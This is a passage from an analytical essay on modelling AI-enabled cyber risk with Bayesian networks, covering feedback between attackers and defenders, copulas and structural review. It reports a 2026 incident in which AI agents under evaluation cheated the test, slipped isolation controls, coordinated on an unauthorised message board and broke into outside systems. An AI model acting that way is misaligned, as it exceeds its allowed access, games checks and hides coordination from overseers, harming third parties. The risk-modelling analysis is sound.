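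Another simplification is that each step either succeeds or fails. An intruder may get into a network but leave traces that make later detection more likely. Representing this would require a third state, such as "succeeded but left traces". An expert would then have to give four probabilities for each later step instead of one, because the probabilities of a clean success and of a success that leaves traces would each depend on which kind of success came before.

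### Attackers and defenders who respond

Attackers respond to profits, and defenders respond to losses. A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so an analyst represents this feedback by copying the network for each period and drawing arrows from one copy to the next, as with the tanks that could ignite each other.

Suppose each year's copy has three nodes: the number of attackers, the strength of the defences and the size of the losses. The chance of high losses depends on the other two nodes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

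| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| Few attackers | 5% | 20% |
| Many attackers | 20% | 60% |

In the first year, there is a 30% chance of many attackers and a 50% chance of strong defences, which gives a 21% chance of high losses. Arrows from the first year's losses to the second year's attackers and defences let the model represent how both sides respond. After high losses, a response by attackers raises the chance of many attackers to 70%, and a response by defenders raises the chance of strong defences to 80%.

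| Who responds to a year of high losses | Chance of high losses in the second year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 21% |
| Attackers only | 32% |
| Defenders only | 14% |
| Both | 22% |

If attackers and defenders both respond, the effects nearly cancel, and a model without feedback gives almost the right answer by luck. A model that includes only the attackers' response looks more realistic but is less accurate. SaferAI's researchers left out detailed modelling of how defenders would react to AI because they expected attackers to adopt it faster. That expectation may hold for a year or two, but a longer forecast would need to include both responses.

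The first year in the example requires six probabilities. The second adds four, two for the attackers and two for the defences, if the analyst reuses the table for losses. If the responses never change, the same ten numbers will cover any number of years. In reality, attacker numbers and defences also depend on what they were the year before, and arrows for these effects raise the total to 14. If AI progress changes every table each year, each additional year needs 12 new probabilities, and a ten-year network needs 114, most of which experts would have to supply.

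Copies of the same network also can't represent attackers who change their methods entirely. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and lock its victims' data, but now increasingly only steals it. In SaferAI's small-enterprise model, an attack fails unless the attackers lock the victim's systems, so the model would count these attacks as failures until someone removed that step. SaferAI's researchers expect to have to revise, retire and replace their models for such reasons.

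### An attack that no human directed

A network also can't assign a probability to a route that nobody has drawn. Murray and colleagues write that combining standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack would give 560 possible cyber scenarios. Every attacker on the list is human, so all 560 would begin with a human attacker, including the nine that SaferAI's researchers kept. According to Jackson and colleagues, the established frameworks in the wider field of cyber risk were designed for human threats and don't treat an AI system as an attacker in its own right.

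In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its AI models, with reduced safeguards and with controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A main cause was that the models were looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

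Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt (2026), in a post of the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200.

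Since there was no human attacker, SaferAI's formula would have given an expected loss of zero however capable the AI models were. SaferAI's researchers built their risk models to study misuse by people, so the incident does not refute their estimates. Murray and colleagues want their method to cover loss of control eventually, and point out that this risk would have no AI-free baseline. Someone could still add up the nine scenarios and mistake the total for the whole cyber risk from AI.

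The three-node example in the first section has a similar omission. It treats the evaluation as a harmless measurement of the AI model, but in July 2026 the attack began during the evaluation. A network for this risk would need nodes for running the test, the strength of the isolation, the monitoring and the agents' tendency to go beyond their task.

It would also have to represent how agents affect one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way onto the internet. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%, and the expected number with access is 1.2. If the first to succeed tells all the others how, that chance is still 70%, but the expected number with access rises to about 840. An analyst who had tested agents one at a time would have no data on this effect.

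### Repairing the structure

The most direct way to fix the model of the five-step attack is to add a node for the attacker's skill, with an arrow to each step. The network then needs 11 probabilities instead of five: one for the share of skilled attackers and two for each step. With this network, the analyst can answer questions that the chain can't handle. For example, if defenders see an attacker complete the first two steps, the probability that the attack succeeds rises from 29.5% to 72%. The analyst can also model AI that helps only unskilled attackers. But experts would have to answer twice as many questions about the steps, and the node helps only if skill is the main factor the steps have in common.

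A copula, the kind of formula that some banks used to link their losses, can represent the dependence without modelling its cause. With a Gaussian copula, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of steps gives a 16.7% chance that all five succeed. A correlation of 0.84 matches how often any two steps succeed together in the example, and gives about 32%, close to the correct 29.5%. The copula needs one extra number if every pair has the same correlation, but ten if they all differ. SaferAI's researchers have avoided copulas because poor estimates of the correlations could do more harm than good. A copula also can't show what would happen if AI helped one group of attackers and not another, so a node for skill is better for estimating uplift.

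Analysts could test for this kind of dependence without observing a complete attack. Two steps that each succeed half the time will both succeed in 25% of attempts if they are independent, but in 41% if attackers differ as much as in the example. A trial with 100 participants would usually distinguish the two cases. The researchers would have to let participants who fail the first step try the second anyway, perhaps by giving them a working starting point. If participants stop when they fail, the trial still provides the probabilities for the full rule, though few participants may reach the later steps.

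Where such evidence is lacking, an analyst can build alternative structures, as Sahlin and colleagues recommend, but can't try them all, because even five nodes allow 29,281 different diagrams without loops. Averaging the results can mislead, since giving equal weight to independent steps and to the mixture of skilled and unskilled attackers produces 16.3%, which is wrong under either assumption. Reporting both 3.1% and 29.5% shows a regulator how much the estimate depends on the choice of structure. The alternatives should come from teams that start from different sources, since several networks built from the MITRE catalogue would probably all leave out the same routes.

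Researchers can also check the structure by asking experts to estimate the total risk directly. Murray and colleagues warn that experts may imagine different mechanisms for each narrow question, so that the combined answer describes no coherent attack. The total can be a number of attacks rather than a dollar loss. SaferAI's central estimates for the small-enterprise scenario, without AI, imply 2,000 attempts a year and a success rate of 3.3%, or about 66 successful attacks a year. Specialists who help firms recover from ransomware could say whether 66 is plausible. If they thought the true figure was 500, the researchers would know to look for a missing dependence or a mistaken input, although the gap alone would not show which of the two was responsible.

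Direct estimates may also miss a route that the experts haven't considered, so someone has to review the network's structure as evidence comes in. A fixed schedule may be too slow. OpenAI reports that one of its teams noticed agents posting messages and gaining internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. A quarterly review could easily have fallen outside those six weeks. Developers should therefore also review a network whenever they observe something that it has no node for, even if no harm has followed.

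Reviewers need testing too. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and covered only the probabilities. Researchers could test reviewers on structure in a similar way, by deleting a step or an important arrow and checking whether the reviewers notice.

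An analyst can also add a node for unlisted routes, much as the noisy-OR allows for unlisted causes of a fever. If three of the last 50 serious incidents fitted none of the network's scenarios, 6% would be a reasonable first guess at the chance that the next one won't either. The harm is harder to estimate, because a single unlisted incident could do more damage than all the listed ones together.
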